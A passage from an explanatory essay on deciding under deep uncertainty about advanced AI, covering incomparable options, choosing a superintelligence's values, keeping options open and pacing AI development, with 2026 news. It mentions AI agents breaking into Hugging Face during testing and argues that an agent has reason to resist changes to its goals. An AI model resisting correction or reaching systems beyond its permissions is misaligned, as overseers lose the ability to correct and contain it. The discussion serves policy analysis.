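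Elliott Thornley showed that we can sometimes reject an option even if no single alternative is always better. Suppose the government can only license the assembler, spend everything on defences against it, or adopt a compromise worth −5 whatever happens. Licensing is worth −40 if the chance of safety is 30 per cent and 40 if it is 70 per cent, while defences are worth 40 and −40 respectively. Each is better than the compromise at some probabilities and worse at others. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 0 at every probability, which is better than −5, so the government has grounds to reject the compromise.

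A judge quoted by Aldred and Tremlett admired the argument but doubted that it would guide anyone. An option can pass the test because it is best under one admissible probability, even if it is terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the future, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another.

The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credited another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in it.

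Another critic thought that apparent incomparability calls for more research. Ten thousand years ago, nobody could tell which of two rocks was heavier if they differed by a milligram, but a modern balance can measure the difference. This is a good reason not to give up early. However, no instrument measures the total consequences of an act, and decisions can't wait thousands of years for one. Research also has remote consequences, as the assembler test shows.

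### Choosing the agent's values

People can sometimes prepare for possibilities without listing them. A woman choosing an executor for her will looks for someone with good judgment who wants what she wants, without trying to foresee every dispute among her children. Bostrom's track hypothesis suggests doing the same with a superintelligence, by influencing its values instead of forecasting its acts. If it shares our goals, its greater abilities may also let it deal with dangers we would never have thought of.

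According to DiGiovanni, such a plan must aim for a worthwhile outcome and reach it without side effects that outweigh it. The second requirement is doubtful for now, since experts failed to predict how fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code would change its values. DiGiovanni doubts the first too. He thinks it's unclear whether people spreading through space would be better for everyone than AIs with other goals doing so, because each description covers so many different futures.

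A plan that worked perfectly could also make our mistakes permanent. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagined that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked the benefits of science. If those people could have built a superintelligence with their values, their mistakes might have been impossible to correct. This is a reason to want an agent that lets people change its goals, but an agent has a reason to resist such changes because they could keep it from achieving its current goals.

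### Keeping options open

A backup protects computer files against theft, spilled drinks and faults that nobody has discovered, so the owner doesn't need to list every way she could lose them. Reversible decisions offer the same protection, because people only have to notice that something has gone wrong.

Vinding recommends saving money, training capable people and doing research because people may discover that a policy does the opposite of what they intended. Anyone who saved can then spend the money on something better, but those who spent everything on the policy have lost theirs. The more such discoveries we expect, the better saving looks compared with committing to one plan.

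Some opportunities disappear while people wait. Money saved for a better treatment next year doesn't help patients who die this year. Saving also makes sense only if people's future selves share their current aims, because otherwise the money may be spent on different ones. And keeping options open is of little use if a superintelligence can remove them all at once, so people would have to use them before it arrives.

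### Buying time to learn

Slowing AI development would give people longer to study each system before the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

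The argument for pacing is much like the argument for testing the assembler first, or for releasing an engineered organism in one town before the others. If AI systems might all share an unknown fault, people gain a lot by finding it in one before they build the rest. Evaluators inside a company could help by noticing problems before a release and telling people outside.

ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his own company's delay of a model (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On this view, each company can hold back a product when it finds a problem. But holding back a product does not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

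Competition is a more serious difficulty. A company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Countries face the same problem, as in the race that Vinge imagined. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

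A slowdown could also backfire in ways we would expect from DiGiovanni's argument. If companies kept buying chips while they held back their largest training runs, the next system might be a bigger jump than the one they postponed. Sick people would wait longer for any cures AI might find. And if a slowdown made everyone feel safer, there might be less pressure to solve the underlying problems.

These objections are weaker when people know what they want to find out. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A two-week pause gives rivals little advantage, and engineers can check whether a new barrier stops agents from reaching the internet. Pausing for several years to find out whether a superintelligence would be safe would give rivals a much larger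 advantage, and people would first have to agree on which results would justify ending the pause.
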